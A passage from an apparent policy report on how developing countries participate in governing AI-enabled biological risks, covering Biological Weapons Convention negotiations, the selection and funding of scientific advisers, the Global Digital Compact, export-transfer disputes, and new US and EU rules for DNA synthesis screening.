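Delegations that attend do not all participate equally. Only about a dozen spoke at the BWC's shortened meeting in December 2025. The BWC's working group had a full week in August 2026, but CBW Events noted that few delegations spoke on the first day.

The format of the talks made it harder for small delegations to take part. On the third day the chair moved the talks into parallel private groups, five of which met that day, and several delegations had only one person available most of the time. Some smaller delegations privately admitted that they could not follow everything. In the February session, informal talks began at eight in the evening, which caused a similar problem. NTI also observes that many BWC delegations have limited personnel and resources. The private groups sped up the negotiation and produced most of the week's compromises, but they also shut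 out the smallest delegations.

However, the people running those groups came largely from developing economies. The overall chair is Brazilian, and the two vice-chairs are French and Georgian. Seven countries led the five private groups. Four of them are developing economies (India, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa), and the other three are Canada, the Netherlands and Norway.

India, Norway and Pakistan were responsible for some of the hardest subjects in the talks. India and Norway handled sanctions and the long dispute over refusals to export. India drew much of its text from earlier Biological Weapons Convention conferences and the chemical weapons treaty, and members had agreed on part of it by the last day. Pakistan led the group on science and technology, which settled how often the proposed scientific advisers would report.

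Pakistan and India had similar roles in February. CBW Events describes how Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, worked for several days on four linked paragraphs, partly about merging databases of offers of help into a single portal. He reported that his text left everyone "equally unhappy", and members adopted it. An Indian diplomat found the cost-sharing wording that allowed members to agree on another paragraph, and a Filipina diplomat worked with a Canadian on the proposed fund for technical help.

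Diplomats from developing economies have helped lead international talks since at least 2025. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) lists diplomats from Panama, Thailand, Indonesia and Australia as leaders of the talks on national laws. Its *International cooperation and assistance* (2025) lists an Argentine and a Dane as leaders of the discussion of help for countries under biological attack.

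Niger influenced the agenda on 18 August. When the chair asked which paragraphs delegations wanted to work on, nobody suggested any at first. Iran and France then proposed ways of organising the discussion, while Niger proposed starting with the annex on a mechanism for international cooperation, the part of the package that many developing economies most want. The chair agreed, and delegates spent much of the day on that mechanism and the scientific mechanism.

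These examples are strong evidence that developing economies have some influence on the BWC, but weaker evidence that they get what they want. A diplomat who leads a drafting group has to find words that everyone can accept, which may leave less room to push for national aims. Most of the leaders also came from countries with fairly large diplomatic services. Niger is the exception, and one delegate's good suggestion does not show that the poorest countries usually set the agenda.

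Written proposals are another sign of influence, though an unreliable one. Delegations submitted 44 working papers to the December 2025 meeting, and low- and middle-income countries led about half of them. Many of these were probably speeches that delegations had no time to give. Joint papers can also exaggerate support. Russia submitted one on behalf of 18 governments, seven of which, including Niger, had no delegation at the meeting. Ireland's joint paper named 50 governments, four of which were absent.

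### Who chooses the scientific advisers

The proposed BWC science mechanism would have a small committee of up to 25 members to write its reports. Under an arrangement that gained support in February, governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would compile a list, and the review conference would adopt the list as a package. Many delegations also want the committee's members to come from the mechanism's larger group, which is open to experts from every member country. A country that could not spare an expert for the larger group would then be unable to get a seat on the committee, although the draft rules would let it send an observer.

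Delegations disputed the wording on geography and gender in the draft text on choosing the experts. CBW Events reports that Niger asked in August to replace "geographical distribution" with "geographical representation", and for the choice to reflect "equitable geographical representation" instead of giving it "due reflection". Niger wanted the balance to be achieved, whereas the older wording let governments aim for it and fall short. Many delegations spoke in favour, and only the United States did not join a consensus on the passage.

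In February, the United States had wanted to remove all references to geographical and gender balance. CBW Events does not give the US reasons, but since the passage covered gender as well as geography, the objection may have had little to do with Niger's amendment. Choosing experts on merit alone is a reasonable position, particularly for a committee that has to understand both virology and machine learning. The argument for it is weaker here because governments, rather than scientists, would nominate the candidates whichever wording prevailed.

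The amendment would not settle what counts as equitable either. The Asia-Pacific group would get about seven of the 25 seats if they were allocated by the number of BWC members in each region, about 14 if they were allocated by population, and five if they were divided equally among the five UN groups.

A rehearsal in Trieste in February 2024 offers some evidence on whether regional balance and expertise conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, brought together 38 people from 32 countries to act as scientific advisers to the BWC on AI. The partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records that all five UN regional groups were represented. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and the two rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina. A specialist from the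 University of Pretoria gave one of the three opening talks, on AI for monitoring pests and managing disease in South Africa.

In two days the group accepted a shared account of AI's risks and benefits for the treaty. It singled out AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant and saw a case for a temporary group of specialists to study it further. This shows that an organiser with good contacts can find capable people in every region, but not that governments would nominate them, because the organisers chose the participants themselves and credited much of the success to their own networks. The group also did not have to agree on recommendations, which is where a real committee would come under political pressure.

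Private bodies choose their experts by invitation, and the balance of the experts' nationalities is often hard to check. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* announces a statement on AI and biology by more than 35 experts. It calls them international but does not give their countries. NTI is more specific about a working group on testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities. The group's experts come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is the only developing economy represented, and no expert comes from an organisation in a low-income country.

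That group consists of organisations that make or run such tests, so its membership may simply reflect where the tests take place. Makers of biological AI tools are more widespread. The survey cited by Chan and colleagues found tools in 76 countries and none in well over a hundred others. But a country with one small university project counts the same as the United States in that figure.

The pool of experts may slowly broaden. The BWC's staff run a fellowship for young scientists from the Global South, and applications for its fourth round opened in February 2026.

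### Who pays

BWC members share the treaty's compulsory costs on a scale that follows the UN's own, which depends mainly on national income. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses a very similar scale, so its accounts show roughly who pays. In FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), the United States owes 22% of the total, and China, a developing economy, owes the second-largest share at 20%. Japan owes 7%, Germany almost 6% and the United Kingdom 4%, bringing the five countries' combined share to about 59%.

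Of these five countries, only Germany had paid any of its 2026 contribution by the end of February 2026. It was still early in the year, and four of the five owed nothing from earlier years, but the United States owed $90 million and €58 million in arrears.

At the other end of the UN scale, the poorest and smallest countries pay as little as 0.001%. On the BWC's 2017 budget, that would have been a fee of about $11, which is too small to keep a country from taking part. A flight to Geneva and a week in a hotel cost hundreds of times as much, and the country also needs an official who can spend the week there.

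CBW Events reports that 33 experts from developing countries attended the August 2026 session through a sponsorship programme run by the BWC's staff. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for it. Kazakhstan and the Philippines are middle-income countries, so not all the money came from rich countries. The United States and China, the two largest payers on the compulsory scale, did not contribute to the programme.

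Sponsoring thirty-three people is useful when some delegations have only one member, but this participation is fragile because it depends on what six donors decide to give each time. A sponsored expert can help for a week, but the talks continue between sessions, when the chair consults delegations roughly once a month. A diplomat posted to Geneva can follow those consultations much more easily.

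The dispute over a larger fund for technical help is partly about how much influence donors should have. India recalled in August that the fund was originally going to use compulsory contributions, and that members had switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus. The change gave donors more power. In February, delegates discussed letting any member that gave more than 10% of the fund's yearly target observe its steering group, with a threshold of 20% for donors that are not members of the treaty. Some delegates thought this would give funders too much influence, and others thought funders would not give without it.

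The European Union cannot join the BWC as a state, so whether outside donors can contribute matters a great deal to its members. The Netherlands warned in August that it was unlikely to give money on its own if the EU couldn't contribute. The United States objected to outside donors but did not make its reasons clear. All the other speakers in the open session, including developing economies that would presumably receive the help, favoured a wider pool of donors. India suggested giving outside donors a place on a larger advisory group, to keep the steering group small.

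### Whether broad forums are weak forums

The evidence on AI mostly supports the view that developing economies get seats only where nothing important happens. The UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel include many developing economies but have no power to adopt rules. Among the groups whose members test AI models, the network of AI institutes began with Kenya as its only developing economy, and NTI's working group, which deals most directly with the dangerous abilities, includes only China.

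Older treaties do not fit this pattern as well. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and more members than the BWC, and the World Health Organization has nearly universal membership and can adopt binding rules. A forum can evidently have both wide membership and technical strength when states are willing to pay for them. The AI institutes' network and NTI's forum have narrow membership but no power over companies. The Australia Group has no legal powers, but its lists are influential because its members control the exports.

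The Security Council is the main exception among narrow bodies. Ten of its fifteen seats rotate by region, so developing economies are always present. However, China is the only one with a veto, and that veto does little to help other developing economies such as Niger.

The current BWC talks, which run by consensus, partly test Lewis's argument for limiting negotiations to a few major powers. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States was alone in its position on the choice of advisers and on outside donors in August. In February, it concluded that "just a few delegations" were delaying progress. If so, the delays come mainly from large or determined states, and at least two of these, Russia and the United States, would almost certainly be in Lewis's smaller group.

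Silence from the smallest delegations is harder to interpret. They may be content with the draft, or another country may already have raised their objection. A delegation with only one diplomat may also have been at another meeting when the others discussed the paragraph it cared about.

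## How low participation affects which risks count

Nearly half of the BWC's African members missed its December 2025 meeting, and most developing economies are outside the network of AI institutes. Critics say that absences like these distort which risks international forums take seriously. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Forums choose which risks to work on.
2. Participants bring their own priorities to that choice.
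3. Richer and poorer states have different priorities.
4. Nobody else effectively presses the priorities of an absent state.

If all four premises are true, the risks that most worry absent states will get too little attention. Critics rarely state the fourth, and it has the least evidence.

### Who sets the agenda, and for whom

Forums choose their subjects. Britain called the first AI summit, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and made safety one of seven themes. Shortly before the Indian summit, Butchello, who works on biological policy at NTI, complained that the intersection of AI and biology still wasn't getting enough attention, although Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm.

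Rich countries were already moving away from the safety framing before a developing economy hosted a summit. Butchello describes a general turn away from it after 2023, and France held an "AI Action Summit" in 2025. It is therefore unclear from the summits how much having a developing host contributed to the shift away from safety.

A diplomat from a developing economy put AI near the top of the agenda at the BWC. CBW Events reports that Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian chair, opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses. He warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse, and said closing that gap was the reason for the group's work.

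Diplomats follow instructions from their governments, so the second premise is almost true by definition for them. But those instructions may not reflect what the country's people fear. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) begins its list of malicious uses with surveillance and threats to elections. It describes activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda who worry about facial-recognition cameras that their own authorities have installed. The Ugandan police say the cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A Ugandan delegate is unlikely to propose those cameras as a global risk, so an extra seat for the government would not put this fear on the agenda.

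Governments may also attend meetings without speaking. An opinion article about South Africa, ITWeb's *SA will be too slow to steer global AI regulation* (2026), argues that many countries know they can't set the agenda on AI and save their political capital for matters that affect them more directly. The article offers no data, but its explanation would fit how few delegations speak at BWC meetings.

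### What the tests measure and what poorer states fear

The best-known biological tests of AI models, including the virology troubleshooting questions and the Massachusetts trial with novices, measure how much the models could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses a similar standard. Its April 2025 version rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

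Biosecurity specialists outside the companies have similar concerns. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that malicious people could use AI agents to develop harmful organisms, and that AI could help such organisms escape disease surveillance, resist medicines and get past DNA synthesis screening. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*, several leading AI companies have signed an open letter urging American lawmakers to strengthen safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons.

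Developing states talk more about diseases that already exist and about who gets the medicines. Governments at the WHO have been negotiating since July 2025 over how to share dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes the opening of their ninth meeting, where Algeria, speaking for the African Group and three other countries, said that access to pathogens and a fair share of the benefits must be inseparable. Pakistan and India took a similar position for their regions. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

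*Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on weak laboratories and limited oversight. Most of its seven authors work in Africa, including at institutions in Botswana, Cameroon and Mozambique. They found that African countries typically put biosafety under one ministry, biosecurity under defence and AI under a third department. None of the national rules they reviewed requires a scientist to tell a biosafety committee that AI helped design an experiment. They also point out that many African laboratories order DNA from foreign suppliers and run their analyses on foreign computers, so foreign companies decide which checks apply.

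Crops and livestock come up less often, though Cuba's 1997 complaint under the BWC was about crop-eating insects. Agriculture employs about half of all workers in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with a few per cent in most rich countries. Neither the virology questions nor the Massachusetts trial covered how to detect or contain a disease of cassava or cattle.

The two lists differ partly because the two groups can do different things. A company tests whether its chatbot will help with weapons because it can then block those answers, but such tests cannot help repair a laboratory in Khartoum. Anthropic or OpenAI would probably run the same tests even if every African government belonged to the network of AI institutes.

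### How far priorities really differ

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests more overlap than the argument assumes. The study surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and could revise their own. Of the experts, 79% came from Europe or North America.

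In the survey, experts named the three AI risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, named by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The last two are also prominent in the African agenda, where Segun and colleagues warn about dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies and about AI-generated falsehoods during elections. The panel, made up mostly of Europeans and North Americans, therefore shared several of the concerns that Africans raise, although some members had volunteered and may worry about AI more than other experts do.

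Segun and colleagues also write that disinformation led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2020. A chatbot that easily produced such disinformation could make an outbreak worse without helping anyone design a pathogen. Tests of whether a model can help build a virus would not measure this danger. Disinformation is a familiar topic in rich countries too, however.

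Most developing-country governments have not published a position on AI and biology. NTI's *Risky Business* found that about 38 (27%) of 141 countries in the Global South had a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. A more recent review by Masisi and colleagues found the same omission in Nigeria's strategy, which covers farming, health care and education but has nothing specific on AI-assisted design of pathogens.

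If a government's strategy omits a risk, the government may think the risk is small, or it may have nobody to write about it. Masisi and colleagues reviewed documents chosen for relevance and did not survey officials. There appears to be no regional survey of how governments rank the dangers of AI in biology. The evidence therefore suggests that richer and poorer states emphasize different risks, but nobody can yet list the priorities missing from the forums.

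### Thresholds and evidence

The thresholds that define a catastrophe can make some countries' losses count for less. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run with six experts because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that.

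A fixed dollar threshold is much higher, relative to income, for a poor country than for a rich one. Suppose a country produces $20 billion a year, a quarter of it from farming, and a disease destroys a year's farm output. The loss is $5 billion, or 25% of national income, which the scale classes as "severe". A $5 billion loss in the United States would be in the same class, although it is less than 0.02% of yearly output there. The poorer country would have to lose five years of total output to reach the catastrophic level.

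Counting deaths avoids this bias because a death counts the same everywhere. If the lost harvest led to a famine, the deaths could move the disaster up the scale. The bias therefore matters most for diseases that ruin farmers without killing many people.

The experts also rated agriculture as one of the less vulnerable sectors, which Saeri and colleagues associate with its limited use of AI. That explanation fits risks such as faulty automated decisions, but an AI-designed disease can destroy crops on a farm that uses no AI. A panel with more members from farming economies might have rated agriculture higher, though nobody has tested this. Academics set the thresholds by adapting earlier scales, and governments did not vote on them, so the thresholds were not a result of low participation at the United Nations.

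Company policies work in a similar way. The same OpenAI framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outbreak like the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people would meet the first threshold, but the loss of almost any African country's whole harvest would fall short of the second.

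The evidence that experts work from is also uneven. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced biosurveillance for antimicrobial resistance in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that most of the datasets for using AI against drug-resistant infections come from high-income countries. A model trained on them may give wrong answers about infections in Africa. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that drug resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, with the highest death rate in western sub-Saharan Africa. Faulty AI could be responsible for only a small part of such a toll, but it can cause harm without any malicious user.

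More seats would not by themselves close that gap in the data. Masisi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of researchers in most African countries can use high-performance computers, and having every African government at every meeting would not change that. A forum can help by commissioning studies on neglected subjects. In the BWC, the proposed science mechanism would do this, and it could have temporary groups on specific topics. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members disagreed in February over whether the yearly meeting, as well as the five-yearly review conference, should be able to set up such groups. In August, members provisionally agreed on the paragraph about creating them. In February, delegates also could not agree on whether to name organisations such as the WHO as partners, which would tie the mechanism more closely to work on natural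 disease.

Some delegations wanted the mechanism's scientists to report by consensus, though many of them accepted that a report could set out divergent views. Including divergent views would protect minority opinions better than requiring everyone to approve the report, but the report would still contain only the opinions of experts who took part.

### "Safety" in the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who was part of the negotiating team, told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that the early division over AI was about how to frame it. Civil society groups and many Western governments treated it mainly as a human rights issue. Many developing countries, still recovering from the pandemic and earlier economic shocks, wanted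 to discuss it as a tool for development, with attention to skills, access and inclusion.

When AI safety came up, there was "a fair bit of pushback". Dwan recalled that some developing countries asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They suspected that AI safety might become something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the others agreed not to have them and were promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. Many developing countries think the suppliers of nuclear technology have since withheld more than the treaty requires. If governments treated powerful AI models in the same way, a few countries would have them and everyone else would have to apply for permission to use them.

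It is unclear who resisted. The transcript attributes the pushback to "both developing countries" that were interested in safety and developing countries that were suspicious of it, and the first "developing" may be a slip for "developed". Dwan names no governments, and her account is one participant's memory of events about two years earlier. But she is well placed to know, and other records support what she says about priorities. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, which appears to be an automated summary of an early consultation, reports that Bangladesh asked for the preamble to recognise the digital divide and aligned itself with Uganda, which spoke for the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

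Both concerns reached the final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). Its opening paragraphs say that international cooperation must close "all digital divides" and set the goal of an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future". The Compact limits these commitments to the non-military domain. The developing countries did not get everything they wanted. The second paragraph of a June 2024 draft said that closing the divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", which is diplomatic language for money and technology. The same passage in the adopted text omits that sentence. Elsewhere, the Compact asks the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding of AI skills and capacity.

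Developing countries also evidently accepted the word "safety" when access came with it, so their suspicion was narrower than a general dislike of safety. In March 2024, during the Compact talks, the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which linked safety to sustainable development throughout.

The Compact is good evidence that developing countries bring their own priorities to negotiations and can change the text. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when they are absent, because every UN member could take part in the talks. If most developing countries had stayed away, the Compact might have covered safety more and the digital divide less, but there were no such talks to compare it with.

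### Transfer controls and Article X

The BWC gives its members competing obligations on trade. Article III forbids them to transfer biological weapons or help anyone acquire them. Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes and says that the treaty should not hamper their economic or technological development.

Both articles can apply to the same sale of dual-use equipment. Suppose a vaccine institute in Iran orders a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, from a European company. The company's government cannot rule out that the fermenter would be diverted to weapons, so it refuses the export licence, citing Article III. Iran replies that the institute makes vaccines and that the refusal breaks Article X. Iran has no neutral body to appeal to, and if the decision rests on secret intelligence, the exporting government cannot fully explain it.

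This argument is decades old. At the August 2026 session, the chair treated it together with "unilateral coercive measures", which mostly means economic and trade sanctions. CBW Events calls this probably the most challenging subject still open. An early exchange in the full meeting gave little sign of what a compromise might be, and the chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for new wording. In a separate closed group led by India and Norway, one of the leaders saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

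India then proposed language on the subject for a new advisory group on international cooperation. Delegates argued over apparently small differences in wording. Some wanted the text to cite Article X by number, while others preferred a general reference to the treaty. Some wanted it to protect "peaceful uses", and others "purposes not prohibited under the Convention", a phrase that resembles one in the chemical weapons treaty. Delegates also asked how much work a proposed system of voluntary reports would create.

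On the last day, members provisionally agreed on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers. They reached agreement by rewording it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, so it probably commits nobody to anything new. They also accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open, but importing countries gained no right to overturn a refusal.

Poorer members have nevertheless turned Article X into bargaining power. The package contains one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and in August delegates rearranged the two texts to mirror each other. A government that wants scientists to advise the BWC on AI therefore has to accept progress on cooperation too. CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to wonder about moving the work elsewhere if the talks fail, and it suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which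 bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X. Moving there would make it easier to agree on scientific advice, but developing countries would lose their main source of bargaining power, even though none of them would be excluded from the talks.

The wording could eventually matter for AI, because Article X covers information as well as equipment, and a biological model is arguably a form of information. If a government barred a company from giving such a model to users in certain countries, those users could object on the same grounds as the Iranian institute. A company that chose to withhold the model for its own reasons would be harder to challenge, because the BWC binds states.

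### Whether absence changes the outcome

The transfer dispute counts against the fourth premise. International cooperation is the first of the seven subjects that the BWC's working group must examine, and members discuss transfers at length at every review conference. A country that misses a meeting can be fairly sure that Cuba, India, Iran or Pakistan will raise transfers.

Larger developing countries may speak for poorer ones that are absent and still leave out what those countries need most. Refused export licences matter most to countries that can afford fermenters and have trained people to run them. The priorities that Masisi and colleagues set out for Africa are more basic, and include training for the officials who review experiments, coordination between ministries and minimum checks on imported DNA. It is plausible that such needs are left out, but the absent governments have not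 said so.

The consensus rule gives small states some protection, but a delegation can use its veto only if it is present and willing to object, and a veto cannot put a neglected risk on the agenda. Niger did influence the order of work in August by attending, but changing one day's schedule is a much smaller step than changing which risks the treaty covers.

Developing countries also disagree with one another, so they have no single set of priorities that the forums could neglect. They took both sides in Nairobi over a new expert group on synthetic biology, and India belongs to the Australia Group of exporters. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* notes that Argentina joined Russia in dissociating itself from the Global Digital Compact, and treats this as a sign of wide unease in the Global South about losing national autonomy. One government's refusal is weak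 evidence for that, particularly since Bangladesh and the G77 had wanted the Compact to do more.

A more serious objection is that poorer states may gain the most from a focus on catastrophe. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that gaps in health care and biosecurity make many countries in the Global South especially vulnerable to natural and man-made biological threats. Think Global Health makes the same point about fragile states, which may not produce an engineered disease but could suffer the worst damage from one. It gives the example of Sudan, where armed forces seized the National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum in 2023. The building held live samples of cholera, polio and measles, and power cuts threatened their containment. If a safeguard in California prevents an engineered pandemic, Sudan benefits even if it took no part in AI governance.

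This is a good reason for poorer states to want catastrophic risks on the agenda, but it doesn't determine which remedies they should prefer. Blocking a chatbot's answers reduces the chance of a deliberate attack, while a laboratory with trained staff and reliable electricity reduces the damage from any outbreak, including the natural ones that happen every year. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Singapore institute RSIS, warns of deliberate release and also of a third danger, accidental release.

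Countries can also agree on a danger but want different kinds of oversight. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility*, an apparently automated summary of a panel discussion, describes speakers accepting that AI moves biological risk from the laboratory to the design stage. They thought a single authority in Delhi would not work for a country as varied as India, and favoured local review panels trained in both AI and biosafety. Absence probably does the most harm at this level of detail, because a forum of governments with AI institutes will naturally consider the remedies that such institutes can carry out.

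The division over safety itself seems to be shrinking. Dwan sees greater cohesion now than during the Compact talks, and an emerging consensus that governments need to discuss safety. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had moved in that direction by 2025, when its *Global Digital Compact* described an urgent need to regulate digital technology, particularly AI. In July 2026 the UN's Global Dialogue devoted a session of nearly three hours to safe, secure and trustworthy AI (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). ITWeb goes further and reports that most of the world agreed in Geneva, but it says this is based on rumours and anecdotes.

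By September 2026, the most visible disagreement over AI at the UN was between leaders from the Global South, who joined the Secretary-General in calling for coordinated global action, and President Trump, who told the same meeting that the risks were vastly overblown. Previously, it had been between rich countries that feared AI and poor ones that wanted it. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the yearly debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

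Developing countries complained less about which risks the world had chosen than about who was making the rules. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries should not be mere recipients of standards that they "did not adequately participate in shaping". She has a strong case for AI models, since the companies and institutes that set the tests for dangerous biology include almost nobody from countries like hers. Her case is weaker for biological weapons, because her country belongs to the BWC and could have attended the December 2025 meeting but sent no delegation.

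## Who bears the cost of safeguards and who gets the benefits

A safeguard can protect a country that had no part in writing it, but it can also make research slower and more expensive for that country's scientists. Rich countries and their companies have done most to shape DNA synthesis screening and managed access to biological models. Developing countries have pushed hardest for benefit sharing, which would give the suppliers of genetic data a share of what others earn from that data.

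### How a supplier checks an order

Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, one short stretch at a time. Under the 2024 US framework, each stretch was 200 letters long (Center for Health Security, 2025). An order of 1,000 letters contains 801 overlapping stretches of that length, or 951 if each stretch is 50 letters long. Shorter stretches are also more likely to match something by chance, so staff have more false alarms to sort out.

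Harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones, so an ordered sequence's resemblance to a harmful organism's is weak evidence of danger by itself. Guidance from the American health department, HHS (2023), therefore uses a "best match" test. The supplier finds the known sequence closest to the one ordered and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a regulated organism or toxin. The 2024 framework also let suppliers exempt matches that posed no known risk.

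In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, writes that if an order still looks worrying, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. It then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

This method works best when a threat resembles something already in the database. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs were dangerous, and the software's makers sent out fixes before the study appeared. Under the American framework, screening was due to consider what sequences do, as well as what they resemble, from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard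 Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a policy that carries penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

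A researcher who breaks the new US rules on synthetic DNA can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

The biosecurity specialists quoted there welcomed the policy but found many gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that a determined person could buy fragments shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. The policy also does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to suppliers generally. Mondaq's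 *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that one of them would have the Commerce Department require screening of both orders and customers.

Not everyone asking for stricter rules will pay for them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* considers it an advantage that screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. One could equally call this unfair, because the letter argues that screening is needed because AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons.

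But many suppliers want the rules too. Gammack says that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and that a competitor who skips it may win the business. A compulsory rule removes that advantage, but it could also favour large suppliers over small ones. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to spend time on near matches. A large company can spread such costs over many more orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture as one of the risks, meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

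The cost of enforcement falls on NIST, which has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test software and suppliers. Its duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted it would get the money in time.

### How far the rules reach abroad

Gronvall describes the American policy as applying only inside the United States, but its practical reach may be wider. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep American customers, spreading it through trade without a treaty. Something like this happened under the 2024 framework, when the European supplier Eurofins Genomics declared its compliance in a statement titled *us framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*. The effect will be weaker on suppliers that sell little to Americans. ChinaTalk puts about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers in China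 and warns that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries.

This kind of spread is attractive for a developing country because, even before its government had written any rules, its laboratories would buy from suppliers that screen orders. But its government would have no vote on the standards, and its scientists would have no local regulator to complain to if a supplier wrongly delayed an order.

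The European Union is moving more slowly. Its Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that in mid-2026 the main regulation still had to be translated into all EU languages before Parliament and the member states could formally examine it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*, the position member states adopted that June covered only a companion directive on modified microbes and the processing of organs. If the Act passes with its screening duty intact, it will cover orders from privately funded customers, which the American policy leaves out.

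### A free tool and the people to run it

The non-profit IBBIS gives away its screening software, the Common Mechanism, and SecureDNA screens orders for free anywhere in the world. This removes one large cost for a small supplier in Nairobi or Pune. But as the Hindustan Times article points out, somebody still has to connect the software to the ordering system, assess the orders it flags, protect customers' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. These tasks require paid staff.

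The article proposes that India build a shared service to do this work for small suppliers and laboratories, as it did for digital identity and payments. Suppliers would publish how long reviews take, and customers could appeal if a supplier held an order by mistake. One agency would help suppliers comply, and another would grade them. India has a commercial interest in selling such a service. Getting foreign regulators to accept its assessments may be the hardest part.

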